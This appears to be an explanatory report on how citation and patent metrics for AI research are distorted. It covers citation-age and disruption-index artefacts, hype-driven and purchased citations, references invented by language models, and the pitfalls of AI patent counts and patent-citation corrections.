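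If authors' interest in a paper also fades at a rate δ each year, the mean age of their references becomes 1/(g + δ). Faster growth and faster fading both lower this average in the same way, so an analyst has to measure growth separately before drawing any conclusion about how quickly papers are forgotten. Other changes can outweigh the effect of growth. Park and colleagues report that references across science became older between 1945 and 2010, even though the literature expanded enormously.

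Reference lists can get younger even as old work gets more citations. Suppose a field published 100 papers in 2013, each citing six works more than 15 years old, and 650 papers in 2022, each citing two such works. Citations to old work rose from 600 to 1,300, although the average per paper fell by two-thirds. Whether the field is "forgetting" its past depends on whether one uses the total or the average.

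### Slowing progress and scarce attention

Chu and Evans (2021) offer a reason why disruption might really decline as fields grow. They found that in large fields, citations concentrate on established papers and it is hard for new papers to displace them. Wu and colleagues report in their inventory that the study covered 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, and that the share of disruptive papers fell from about 49% to 13% as fields grew.

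The likely mechanism is a shortage of attention. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. In the larger field, researchers will rely on the famous papers, and a good new idea may never get enough readers to replace an old one. The growth of the literature would then slow progress, even if individual researchers had as many good ideas as ever. Good ideas may instead have become rarer. We can't tell from the falling average which explanation is right, because both lead to more papers that cite the established work.

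The number of highly disruptive papers is more informative than the average. Park, Leahey and Funk found in 2023 that it had stayed roughly constant, and Wu and colleagues list a later study of 41 million papers with the same result for 1965 to 2020. If science were running out of breakthroughs, that number should have fallen. It might even conceal a rise, since longer reference lists push scores down. But a constant number is also what we would expect if researchers only have room for so many new landmarks a year. (Estimates of research productivity bear on the question without using citations.)

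The evidence from AI is mixed. Tang and colleagues scored 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019 and found that average disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then rose sharply, which they connect with deep learning. Another study, which used the meaning of the text instead of citations, found that the disruptiveness of AI researchers' papers declined between 1961 and 2023. Cao and Cai report a noticeable decline in the disruptiveness of AI patents over the past two decades in nearly all subfields.

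The rise after 2014 counts against the idea that a large field must get stuck on its old canon, because deep learning replaced many earlier methods while the field was growing quickly. But the scores of the newest papers in that study may be too high. Petersen and colleagues found that disruption scores fall when the analyst counts more years of citations, and a 2019 paper had only about two years of citations when the study's database, Microsoft Academic Graph, stopped updating in 2021.

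The falling citation age in AI also complicates Chu and Evans's account. If researchers kept citing the same classics, their references should have become older. Perhaps the AI canon is just young, and a five-year-old paper is already an established one. Citations could then be both highly concentrated and recent.

### Baselines and fair comparisons

One way to correct the disruption index is to compare the real citation network with a rewired one. A program repeatedly picks two citations that have the same citing year and the same cited year, and swaps the papers they cite. After many swaps, every paper has as many references and citations as before, with the same spread of years, but the links are otherwise random. A trend that also appears in the rewired network can't come from researchers' choices about which particular papers to cite.

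Holst and colleagues found that average CD fell almost identically in real and rewired networks. They took this as proof that records without references drive the decline, since rewiring doesn't give those records any references. Park and colleagues answered that rewiring also preserves nₖ, so the two averages would fall together anyway. They subtract each paper's average CD in ten rewired networks from its actual CD, then divide by the standard deviation of those ten scores. By this measure, papers did become less disruptive.

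Petersen and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewired scores. Random links almost never produce a later paper that cites both F and one of F's references, so nⱼ is close to zero and every rewired score is close to 1/(1 + R). The standard deviation is therefore tiny, and dividing by it turns small differences into enormous ones. Dividing the real score by the rewired one would be simpler, because it cancels R and leaves CDnok. For F with its longest reference list, 0.01 divided by 1/60 is 0.6, the same as with the shortest.

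Park and colleagues report that CDnok fell in the real networks and stayed flat in the rewired ones. That is evidence of a decline that nₖ did not cause, but the rewired line is flat because nⱼ is almost zero in those networks, which keeps CDnok near 1. The rewired networks can't show what would happen if authors merely started copying more references from the papers they read. A simulated network can include that copying. In the simulations by Petersen and colleagues, CDnok also fell as reference lists grew, by about as much as in real data. They have published their simulated networks, so anyone who proposes a new index can check whether it drifts in a literature with no innovation to measure.

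An analyst could also hold the length of reference lists fixed by drawing ten references at random from each paper, calculating the score from those alone, and averaging over many draws. This removes the advantage of short lists, but not the effect of citing something famous. F's full list has four references, and drawing two of them at random gives an average nₖ of 147.5, because half of the draws include D. Later papers' lists have grown as well, so the analyst would need to sample those too, which would lose many of the citations to F.

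Citation age is best compared between fields that have grown at the same rate for the same length of time. If references in language processing are younger than in astronomy, the reason could be that astronomy has grown more slowly. A difference between fields with the same growth history would be stronger evidence that authors' preferences are responsible. Nguyen and Eger come close to such a test, finding that citation age fell by similar amounts in all the AI categories they studied, from computer vision to language processing. But these categories share many authors and cite many of the same papers, so a habit of ignoring old work could have spread through all of them. A fast-growing field outside AI would be a better control.

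## Citations driven by fashion, imitation and manipulation

Deflators, field averages and rewired networks all count citations equally, whatever the reason for them. Authors may cite a dataset because they trained a model on it, or a famous paper because introductions on the subject usually start with it. Hype-driven citation means citing a work because its topic is prominent, without using it.

Heavy citation alone isn't evidence of hype. If 2,000 teams build systems on an open language model and each cites its technical report, those citations record real use. People who want to show that they are keeping up will also cite the report, and the citation count combines both kinds.

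*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 language-processing conferences. The model classified 21% as drawing support from the cited work, 19% as contrasting with it and 60% as only mentioning it. Many of those mentions are ordinary background, such as the source of a definition, so the hype-driven share is probably well below 60%.

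### Newcomers and the already famous

Newcomers to a popular topic tend to cite the same few papers because they don't yet know the others. If 5,000 newcomers each publish one paper in a year, and four-fifths of them cite the same five well-known papers in their introductions, each of those five gains 4,000 citations, whether or not anybody used it.

The data from Liu and colleagues fit this. Works that human authors only mentioned had about 670 citations on average, against 322 for works they contrasted with their own. The mentioned works were also somewhat older (3.1 years against 2.3), which explains part of the gap. Authors seem to choose more specific papers when they have something to say about them.

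Papers that have already been cited attract more citations because people find them more easily and copy them from other reference lists. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. To see how strong it can be, suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its current share of the total. When they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 50% chance that one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. If a coin toss had decided each new citation instead, the chance of a gap that large would be practically zero.

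Authors judge what they read, so they don't cite blindly. But an early lead alone can produce a large gap in citations between two papers.

### What language models recommend

Researchers now ask language models what to cite, and the models tend to suggest papers that are already highly cited. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, without a search tool, the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of its 274,951 suggestions matched a real work. Of those, about 90% were in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

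One possible explanation is that the model reproduces famous titles correctly and garbles obscure ones, which then drop out of the comparison. Algaba and colleagues tested this by comparing the remaining suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited real references, and found that the suggestions still had more citations.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test on newer models. They removed each citing sentence from their 1,746 papers and asked six models to supply the same number of real works in its place, given the sentences on either side. The papers all appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. The models picked works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans had cited for the same purpose. The difference was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two of the models chose less-cited work than humans did.

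The models favoured well-known work more than human authors did, but they were less likely to cite a paper's own authors or their direct collaborators. They did so in at most 1.6% of cases, compared with 7% to 10% for human authors.

The effect on citation statistics depends on how often authors accept the references that models suggest. Suppose that 28% of the references chosen by people go to the top 1% of papers, compared with 60% of those suggested by models. If models supplied a tenth of all references, the top 1% would receive 31% of citations instead of 28%.

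There is some evidence that language models have begun to steer citations towards prominent authors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that cite nonexistent work, a likely sign that a model supplied part of the reference list. The real references in those papers tended to be to more prominent authors than those in similar papers. However, the papers with invented references also came from less experienced researchers, who tend to cite famous work even without a model's help.

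### References that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large catalogues and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and correct badly parsed titles, and found some of the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such checks, so they used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

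By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in a sample of biomedical journal articles and 1.91% on SSRN, the social-science server. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references in these collections in 2025. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and about 79% of those in arXiv submissions got past the moderators.

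The same problem has been found in peer-reviewed papers at AI conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) over two years. GPTZero, which sells detection tools, scanned the papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

| Conference | Papers checked | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
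|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |
| EMNLP 2025 alone | 4,167 | 154 | 3.70% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 51 | 1.05% |

The counts for the language-processing conferences are minimums, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that named arXiv or an ACL-family conference. The NeurIPS figure includes only confirmed cases, so readers can't tell from the table which conference has the worse problem.

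In 2026 the organisers of ACL found invented references in over 100 papers they had already accepted. They rejected all of these papers, and later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. Jessica (2026) reports that other computer scientists have argued for letting authors correct such papers. The title of the blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, mocks this lenient view.

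Invented references have a tiny direct effect on citation counts, since they make up one reference in 256 on arXiv and the supply of citations grows by several percent a year. They matter more as a sign of how many real references nobody checked, because an author can't have read a paper that doesn't exist. If a model invents a fifth of its suggestions and authors accept them all, there are four unread real references for every invented one. The 0.39% on arXiv would then imply that another 1.6% of references are real but unread. With a better model that invents only one in twenty, it would imply 7.4%. The true figure is higher still if authors catch and delete some of the invented references.

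Invented references can also credit real people. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the listed names to real researchers, who had 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Some of the nonexistent works now have Google Scholar entries, so a later author who looks one up may conclude that it is real.

### Bought and coordinated citations

Some people pay for citations, and citations can also be fabricated. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a scientist at a fictional university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under that name. They posted the papers, which cited only the fictional scientist's own work, on preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations and a rank of 36th in the world for research on fake news.

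The researchers then paid $300 for 50 citations from a company that advertised a citation-boosting service. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same journal, which mainly covers chemistry. Groups of other papers in that journal shared long runs of identical references. In one group, eight papers all cited the same 33 works by one author.

Google Scholar matters because evaluators use it. In a survey of faculty at ten leading universities, most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those who did took the numbers from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so these figures are rough.

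Ibrahim and colleagues propose an index to detect bulk purchases of citations. A scientist's c²-index is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite that scientist at least *n* times. Five authors with suspicious records scored between 23 and 45, while the 99th percentile among scientists with at least 100 citations was 12. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, because people often cite many of their works together. Multiplying the index by the share of citations that arrive in bulk better separates the suspicious authors from the laureates. No laureate exceeded 2 on this adjusted index, and 485 scientists scored 5 or more. A buyer could still avoid detection by buying only one citation per paper.

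Papers are also sold in computer science. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) matched the titles of papers for sale on social media with papers that later appeared in the conference proceedings of IEEE, a large engineering association. It identified 2,062 such papers in 366 proceedings, including nearly a quarter of the papers at one conference, and found signs of citation manipulation among them.

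### Why field averages do not solve this

Field normalisation divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Whether this removes the advantage of a fashionable topic depends on how broadly the analyst defines the field. In a broad field that averages 10 citations, a paper with 60 citations on a fashionable topic scores 6, while one with 12 on a quiet topic scores 1.2.

| Paper | Citations | Average of its subfield | Score against the broad field | Score against its subfield |
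|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashionable topic | 60 | 50 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Quiet topic | 12 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The two scores are linked by an identity:

score against the field = score against the subfield × (subfield average / field average)

The fashionable paper scores 1.2 × 5 = 6.0. Every paper in the subfield gets the factor of 5 because of its topic, so even an average one scores 5.0. Comparing papers with the broad field therefore rewards choosing a popular topic. It also penalises papers on other topics. If one paper in ten is on the fashionable topic, the other nine-tenths average only 5.6 citations, and a typical one scores 0.56.

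Comparing a paper with others in its subfield rewards it for standing out, which is easiest when the other papers are weak. The comparison also removes the factor of 5 even if many researchers took up the topic because its methods work. Real AI subfields do differ in citation impact. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that computer vision had the highest impact of five subfields.

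Neither boundary separates citations that reflect use from those driven by hype within the topic. Suppose the average paper in the fashionable subfield has 50 citations, 10 from people who used it and 40 from people who didn't. Of our paper's 60 citations, 20 could come from people who used it, which is twice the average, or only 5, which is half the average. Its score relative to the subfield would be 1.2 in both cases, because the score depends only on total citations.

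Normalisation can even make buying citations more effective. If an average paper in the quiet subfield has four citations and gains 50 more from a $300 package, its score rises from 1.0 to 13.5. The same purchase adds only 1.0 to a paper's score in the fashionable subfield.

### Reading the citing text

A better correction has to account for why each paper cites another, and language models have made that feasible on a large scale. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the citing sentence, its neighbours, the section heading and the title of the citing paper, and had it sort each citation into the three classes. It processed more than 400,000 passages, including those written by other models, which is far too many to classify by hand.

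Its accuracy was moderate. Compared with the majority view of three human annotators, it reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who assigned citations at random to three classes, in proportions of 21%, 19% and 60%, would agree 44% of the time. With those proportions, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to agreement on about 78% of citations. Results also depend on the model used as judge. A second model found only 5% to 10% of contrasting citations in the machine-written sentences, compared with 11% to 17% for the first.

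These classes also don't show whether a paper used the work it cites. A "supporting" citation may only lend authority to a sentence, while a "contrasting" one may point to a rival method that the authors ran for comparison, which is a use. An analyst who wants to count uses should check, for example, whether the citing authors ran the method, trained on the data or relied on the result.

Classifiers that try to count only real uses of a paper still favour fashionable papers, because they wrongly accept some of the other citations. Suppose two papers each have 12 real uses, but one has 60 citations and the other 20. A classifier that catches 80% of real uses and wrongly accepts 10% of other citations would count 14.4 uses for the first paper (9.6 + 4.8) and 10.4 for the second (9.6 + 0.8). This greatly reduces the first paper's lead, from 200% to 38%, but does not remove it.

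AI-written text will shift this kind of count over time. When GPT-5.1 filled the gaps in the experiment, 41% of its sentences were supporting, compared with 21% for humans, and giving it live web search hardly changed its tone. If such a model wrote a quarter of all citing sentences, the supporting share would rise from 21% to 26% even if researchers' opinions of one another's work stayed the same. Enthusiastic wording is no more reliable. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found in 17 million papers that promotional language had increased in every field since 2000, and faster since 2023.

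The main difficulty in classifying citations is getting the full text. Liu and colleagues needed papers with source files on arXiv, which left them with 1,746 of the roughly 4,200 main-track papers at the three conferences. Authors who post source files may cite differently from those who don't.

Checking whether a paper's main text mentions each of its references takes much less work and catches many purchased citations. Two of the five papers that supplied the bought citations mentioned none of their references in the main text, and the other three left out 69% to 90% of theirs. A program that ignores unmentioned references would remove these citations without anyone having to judge motives.

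Checking that references exist is also fairly easy, but it requires some manual work. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 references and flagged those whose titles had no close match in the databases. That left 2,950 papers to inspect by hand, of which 295 (10%) had an invented reference. Among papers with at least four flagged references, 77% had an invented one, but checking only those papers would have found just 59 of the 295.

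*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten language models and found that requiring at least three to agree on a reference raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models probably agree most often on famous papers, so this filter would remove invented references but increase bias toward popular papers.

The same study trained a classifier on the text of references alone. When tested on models that weren't in its training data, it ranked an invented reference as more suspicious than a real one about 83% of the time. Such a classifier might catch 75% of invented references and wrongly flag 25% of real ones. If 0.39% of references are invented, as on arXiv, only about one flagged reference in 86 would be invented, so looking up the title is a better use of time.

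### When fashion carries information

Researchers may crowd into a topic because its methods work. Deep learning was fashionable in the 2010s, and most researchers who followed the fashion were right to. Correcting citation counts by removing every citation driven by a topic's prominence would also have removed an early sign that the field had found something important.

A method's popularity is better evidence of its quality when more researchers have judged it for themselves. Suppose each researcher who tries a method has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it is better than the old one. If 1,001 researchers try it independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. If only 11 try it independently and the other 990 follow the majority of those 11, the overall majority will be right only about 75% of the time. The method may collect about as many citations in both cases.

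To tell these cases apart, we need evidence that takes more work to produce than a citation. Replication by an unconnected team is the most direct evidence, especially on data that the original authors never saw, though few teams get credit for repeating someone else's experiment. Reuse of code is easier to count, and someone who builds on a program has at least run it. But the count misses ideas that people reimplement from scratch, and it can include copies that nobody runs.

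The timing of citations also helps to distinguish judgement from fashion. Citations that appear within days of a paper's release can hardly reflect much use, although AI agents are shortening the time it takes to try something. Citations that grow after other groups have confirmed the result are more likely to reflect judgement. If people keep using a method after its topic has gone out of fashion, that also suggests they find it useful.

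Later performance gains are the hardest of these to interpret, because popularity can cause them. A topic that attracts ten times as many researchers and ten times the computing power will probably improve even if its central idea is no better than the alternatives. A fairer test is to give the popular method and a neglected alternative the same computing budget and the same amount of tuning, then compare them on a task that neither group of developers chose. Removing the method from a strong system and measuring how much performance drops takes less work, but it overstates the method's value if the developers tuned everything else around it.

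## Patent counts and patent citations

The number of patents, like the number of citations, can rise without any extra progress, because companies apply for patents for legal and commercial reasons and some governments have paid them to do it. Patents should still be harder to inflate than citations, since an application costs money and, in most large countries, an examiner has to accept that the invention is new.

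### Why companies apply

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years after the application. In return, the owner has to disclose how the invention works.

Academics usually want to publish a good result, but a company will patent one only if legal protection is worth more than secrecy. That depends partly on whether the company could detect copying. Engineers can take apart a rival's phone, but they can't inspect the training runs on a rival's servers. A patent on a training method would therefore be hard to enforce and would explain the method to every competitor, so AI companies have good reason to keep their best methods out of the patent record.

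Companies also have reasons to patent inventions they don't plan to use. In defensive filing, a company builds up patents so that any rival that sues it risks being sued in return. If two rivals each double their patents for this reason, their combined patent count doubles even though neither is any safer than before.

Patent counts also depend on what the law allows companies to patent. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that running an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable, which made many software patents harder to obtain and defend. A fall in American software patents after 2014 could therefore reflect the ruling rather than a decline in invention.

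### From application to grant

Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing. The grant often comes two to four years after filing, and many applications are never granted.

To see what these delays do to a patent count, suppose that inventors file 1,000 applications every year and that 600 of them eventually succeed. Offices issue 10% of those 600 patents by the end of the year after filing, 40% by the end of the next, then 70%, 90% and 100%. A database at the end of 2025 would show these figures:

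| Year of filing | Applications published | Patents granted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2021 | 1,000 | 540 |
| 2022 | 1,000 | 420 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 240 |
| 2024 | 500 | 60 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Even if inventors filed the same number of patents every year, a count of granted patents by filing year could seem to fall by 90% between 2020 and 2024, because many recent applications are still pending. This effect is called truncation. An analyst can correct for it by dividing each count by the share of grants expected so far. If that share is 40% for 2023, a count of 240 patents becomes 240/0.4 = 600. The correction is unreliable for the latest years. If offices sped up and issued 15% of patents by the end of the year after filing, instead of the expected 10%, the database would show 90 patents for 2024, and dividing by 0.1 would give 900 instead of 600.

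Counting patents by grant year avoids the false decline, but the counts then reflect older research. Many of the AI patents granted in 2024 come from applications filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studies the law that ended this practice in late 2000 and brought publication forward by about two years. Counts of published US applications therefore start abruptly in 2001, and they are still incomplete because applicants who don't file abroad can ask the office to keep their applications secret until the grant.

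### AI patents in the 2026 AI Index

Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. The number grew by an average of 28.6% a year, equivalent to doubling every 2.8 years. From 2023 to 2024 it grew by only 8.2%, a rate at which it would double in about nine years.

| Area | AI patents granted, 2024 | Share of world total, 2024 | Share of forward citations, 2010–2024 | Uncited after ten years |
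|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97,990 | 74.2% | 29.8% | 44% |
| United States | 15,920 | 12.1% | 51.9% | 19% |
| Europe | 3,890 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 35% |

The chapter's text gives 15,290 American patents, but its chart shows 15,920, which fits the American share of 12.1%. That share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, when China's was much smaller. South Korea leads in patents per 100,000 people with 14.3, followed by Luxembourg with 12.3 and China with 7.0.

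Luxembourg's high rank illustrates how a country's position can depend on which patents are counted as its own. Stanford HAI assigns each invention to the patent office that granted it first, wherever the inventor lives. An American company that receives its Chinese patent before its American one therefore adds to China's total. Luxembourg's rate amounts to only about 80 patents, so a few dozen applications from abroad could explain its rank.

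Stanford HAI identifies AI patents by searching titles and abstracts for AI terms, after machine-translating those in other languages. It also searches by a list of technical codes that patent offices assign to inventions, and merges the two sets of results. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* also combines codes with keywords, and its method is designed so that analysts can easily add new vocabulary. As with papers, each update means recounting the earlier years.

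These searches find many patents that apply existing AI methods to particular products. Stanford HAI's three examples are a headset display, a system that allocates computing resources and one that maps natural hazards. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. Patents like these show that AI is spreading through industry, which can happen quickly even when the underlying models are barely improving.

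### What "higher impact" means

Stanford HAI says that the United States "retains higher-impact patents" despite China's lead in volume. It bases this on forward citations, the citations a patent receives from later patents. American patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024.

The AI Index compares that figure with the American share of patents granted in 2024 alone, which is misleading. Suppose every patent receives one citation a year. Country A received 1,000 patents in 2015 and 1,000 in 2024, while country B received 500 and 5,000. At the end of 2025, each patent from 2015 has ten citations and each from 2024 has one, so country A has 11,000 citations and country B 10,000. A's share of citations is 52%, although it received only 17% of the patents in 2024 and its patents are no better than B's.

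The share of patents that are never cited is better evidence, because Stanford HAI adjusts it for age. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival analysis:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of patents still uncited at the start of month i after publication, dᵢ is the number that receive their first citation in that month, and the product runs over all months up to t. A patent leaves the calculation when its record ends, so a young patent isn't treated as one that will never be cited. By this measure, 44% of Chinese AI patents still have no citations after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones.

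Part of this gap probably comes from citation habits. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and American applicants must legally disclose relevant earlier work they know of, which makes their reference lists longer. Stanford HAI found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. If American patents were cited more only because they were better, Chinese filings should cite them often too.

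*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) finds that Europe has a small share of AI patents but that they show signs of relatively high quality. This fits Europe's 4.2% of citations and 3.0% of recent grants, though the two shares cover different periods, which affects the comparison.

### Counting inventions instead of documents

A company that wants protection in four countries normally needs four patents. A patent family groups all the patents filed in different countries for one invention, so counting families counts each invention once. A stricter rule is to count only families with applications in at least two countries, because a company rarely pays for translation and foreign lawyers unless it expects the invention to be valuable.

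The choice of counting rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose company X files patent applications for one invention in four countries, and company Y files applications for four inventions only in its home country. The companies tie at four if we count applications. Y leads four to one if we count inventions, but X leads one to zero if we count only inventions filed in more than one country.

| Rule | Company X | Company Y |
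|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4 | 4 |
| Patent families | 1 | 4 |
| Families filed in at least two countries | 1 | 0 |

The AI Index already counts patent families, so foreign duplicates don't explain its totals. The US government's Science and Engineering Indicators also use families. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) describes counts of priority patent families, which start from the first application for an invention, and lists national offices whose data have known problems. It divides a patent whose codes cover several technical fields among those fields, so that the field counts add up to the total.

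Counting only inventions filed in several countries would greatly reduce China's lead, since Chinese applicants have long filed most of their patents only at home. But some of those patents protect valuable inventions whose owners sell only in China. The rule favours companies from small countries, which need foreign customers, and undercounts inventions from companies with a large domestic market. It also makes truncation worse, because applicants have a year after the first filing to apply directly abroad, and about 30 months if they use the international application system.

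### Subsidies and their withdrawal

From around 2000, Chinese local governments paid people to file patents, sometimes more than the official fees, so applicants could profit from patenting inventions with no commercial use. In January 2021 China's national patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications by the end of June that year, and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025.

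China received almost three-quarters of the AI patents granted in 2024, so its policies have a large effect on the world total. A 10% fall in Chinese grants would lower that total by about 7.5%. Since grants come years after applications, the end of China's application subsidies in 2021 may have contributed to the slow growth in 2024. Stanford HAI's totals can't be used to separate this effect from a real change in AI research.

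An analyst could estimate the effect of patent subsidies by comparing cities that ended them at different times. Suppose applications fall from 1,000 to 750 in cities that stop paying, and from 1,000 to 950 in similar cities that continue. If the first group had also continued, we would expect it to have 950 applications. The actual 750 is 79% of that, so about 21% of the applications depended on the subsidy. Multiplying earlier counts by 0.79 would make them comparable with later ones.

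This estimate is too high if companies move their filings to cities that still offer subsidies. Applicants may also rush to file before a subsidy ends, which produces a spike followed by a dip, so the analyst should leave out the months around the deadline. The correction also assumes that the subsidised applications had no value, but some may have come from small firms that had a good invention and couldn't afford the fees.

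### Two ways to correct patent citations

Like citations of papers, patent citations grow in number over time and need the same kinds of correction. *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) describes two methods that became standard. One is field normalisation, as for papers. The other estimates how citations usually build up as patents age, then projects each patent's lifetime total.

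The methods can rank the same two patents differently, as in this invented example:

| | Patent from 2012 | Patent from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2025 | 30 | 6 |
| Average for its year and field | 20 | 3 |
| Citations divided by the average | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of lifetime citations expected so far | 80% | 25% |
| Projected lifetime citations | 37.5 | 24 |

Dividing a patent's citations by the average for its year can give a different result from projecting its lifetime citations. Suppose the average 2012 patent has 20 citations so far, 80% of its expected lifetime total, and the average 2022 patent has 3, or 25% of its total. Their projected totals are 20/0.8 = 25 and 3/0.25 = 12. Dividing by each year's average removes this difference, while projecting lifetime citations keeps it, which is right only if the later patents really are less influential.

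To decide how much of such a difference is real, Hall and colleagues model the average number of citations per patent as a product:

citations per patent = field effect × cited-year effect × citing-year effect × lag curve

The cited-year effect allows some years' patents to be more influential than others. The citing-year effect allows for changes in how many citations patents make, and the lag curve describes how citations build up with age. A patent's age is the citing year minus the cited year, so the data can't separate all these effects without further assumptions. Hall and colleagues assume the lag curve keeps the same shape over time.

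That assumption is doubtful for AI. Most AI patents now receive their first citation within two to three years, which Stanford HAI considers relatively fast. If the patent from 2022 had already received 40% of its lifetime citations instead of 25%, its projected total would be 15, not 24. The American law that sped up publication probably changed the curve too, because inventors can read and cite applications sooner.

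### Who makes the citations

Neither correction accounts for why one patent cites another. Patent citations help to establish what is new about an invention, and the inventor may never have read the earlier patents. *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows* (2006) found that examiners added two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent, and all the citations on 40% of patents. An examiner's citation is evidence that two inventions are similar, but it is poor evidence that one inventor learned from the other.

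Applicants can also add enormous numbers of citations. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) show in *Patent citations reexamined* that a small minority of patent applications now generate a large majority of citations, and that patents have become much less technologically similar to the ones they cite. When they repeated several well-known economic studies, they found that outdated assumptions about citations had misled researchers.

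A small minority of patents could make most of the citations. Suppose 95 patents cite ten others each and five cite 400 each. Those five make 2,000 of the 2,950 citations, or 68%. A company's lawyers might attach the same long list to every related application to be sure they have disclosed everything.

Patents with very long reference lists inflate the citation counts of the patents they cite. Dividing a patent's count by the average for its year and field doesn't correct this, because only some patents in each group appear on those lists. One remedy is to give each citing patent a total weight of 1, split equally among its references. Twenty citations from patents with 10 references each then count as 20/10 = 2, while 20 citations from patents with 400 references each count as 20/400 = 0.05. This may discount some citations too heavily if some of the long lists belong to important inventions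 that draw on many fields.

### Predicting how fast a technology improves

The best evidence that patents contain information about progress comes from comparing them with measured performance. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) developed an early version of this approach. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) extended it by examining where a technology's patents sit in the citation network.

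*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) covers 30 technologies with a record of measured performance, such as the energy that a battery stores per kilogram. Each technology's rate of improvement is the slope of the best-fitting line through the logarithm of its performance plotted against time, using only record-breaking values. For processor chips, measured by the number of transistors, the slope is 0.363, which means that performance doubled every 0.693/0.363 = 1.9 years.

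The patent data cover 5.26 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015. A patent is central if many chains of citations between earlier and later patents pass through it. Roughly speaking, one that links three earlier patents to four later ones connects 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The researchers turned this into a score for each technology in four steps:

1. For each patent in the technology, they averaged the centrality of the patents it cites, using only the network as it stood a year earlier.
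2. They compared that average with the averages in 1,000 randomised citation networks, to remove what the growth of the network alone would produce.
3. They ranked the result among all patents filed in the same year.
4. They averaged the ranks over all the technology's patents.

The centrality score depends on the patents that a new patent cites, so an analyst doesn't have to wait years for later patents to cite the new one. Centrality may predict improvement because a technology that builds on central inventions can benefit from advances in many other fields.

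The score has a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured improvement rate, so it accounts for about 64% of the variance. Triulzi and colleagues chose among possible predictors using Monte Carlo cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a formula to a random part of the data and tests it on the rest. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable.

The number of patents is a far worse indicator, showing no correlation with the rate of improvement in the research group's measured data. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which applies the centrality method to 1,757 groups of patents, finds that the size of a group explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates. A field can therefore produce many patents and still improve slowly.

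The estimates for single technologies are much less precise than a correlation of 0.8 may suggest:

| Technology | Measured rate | Rate estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |

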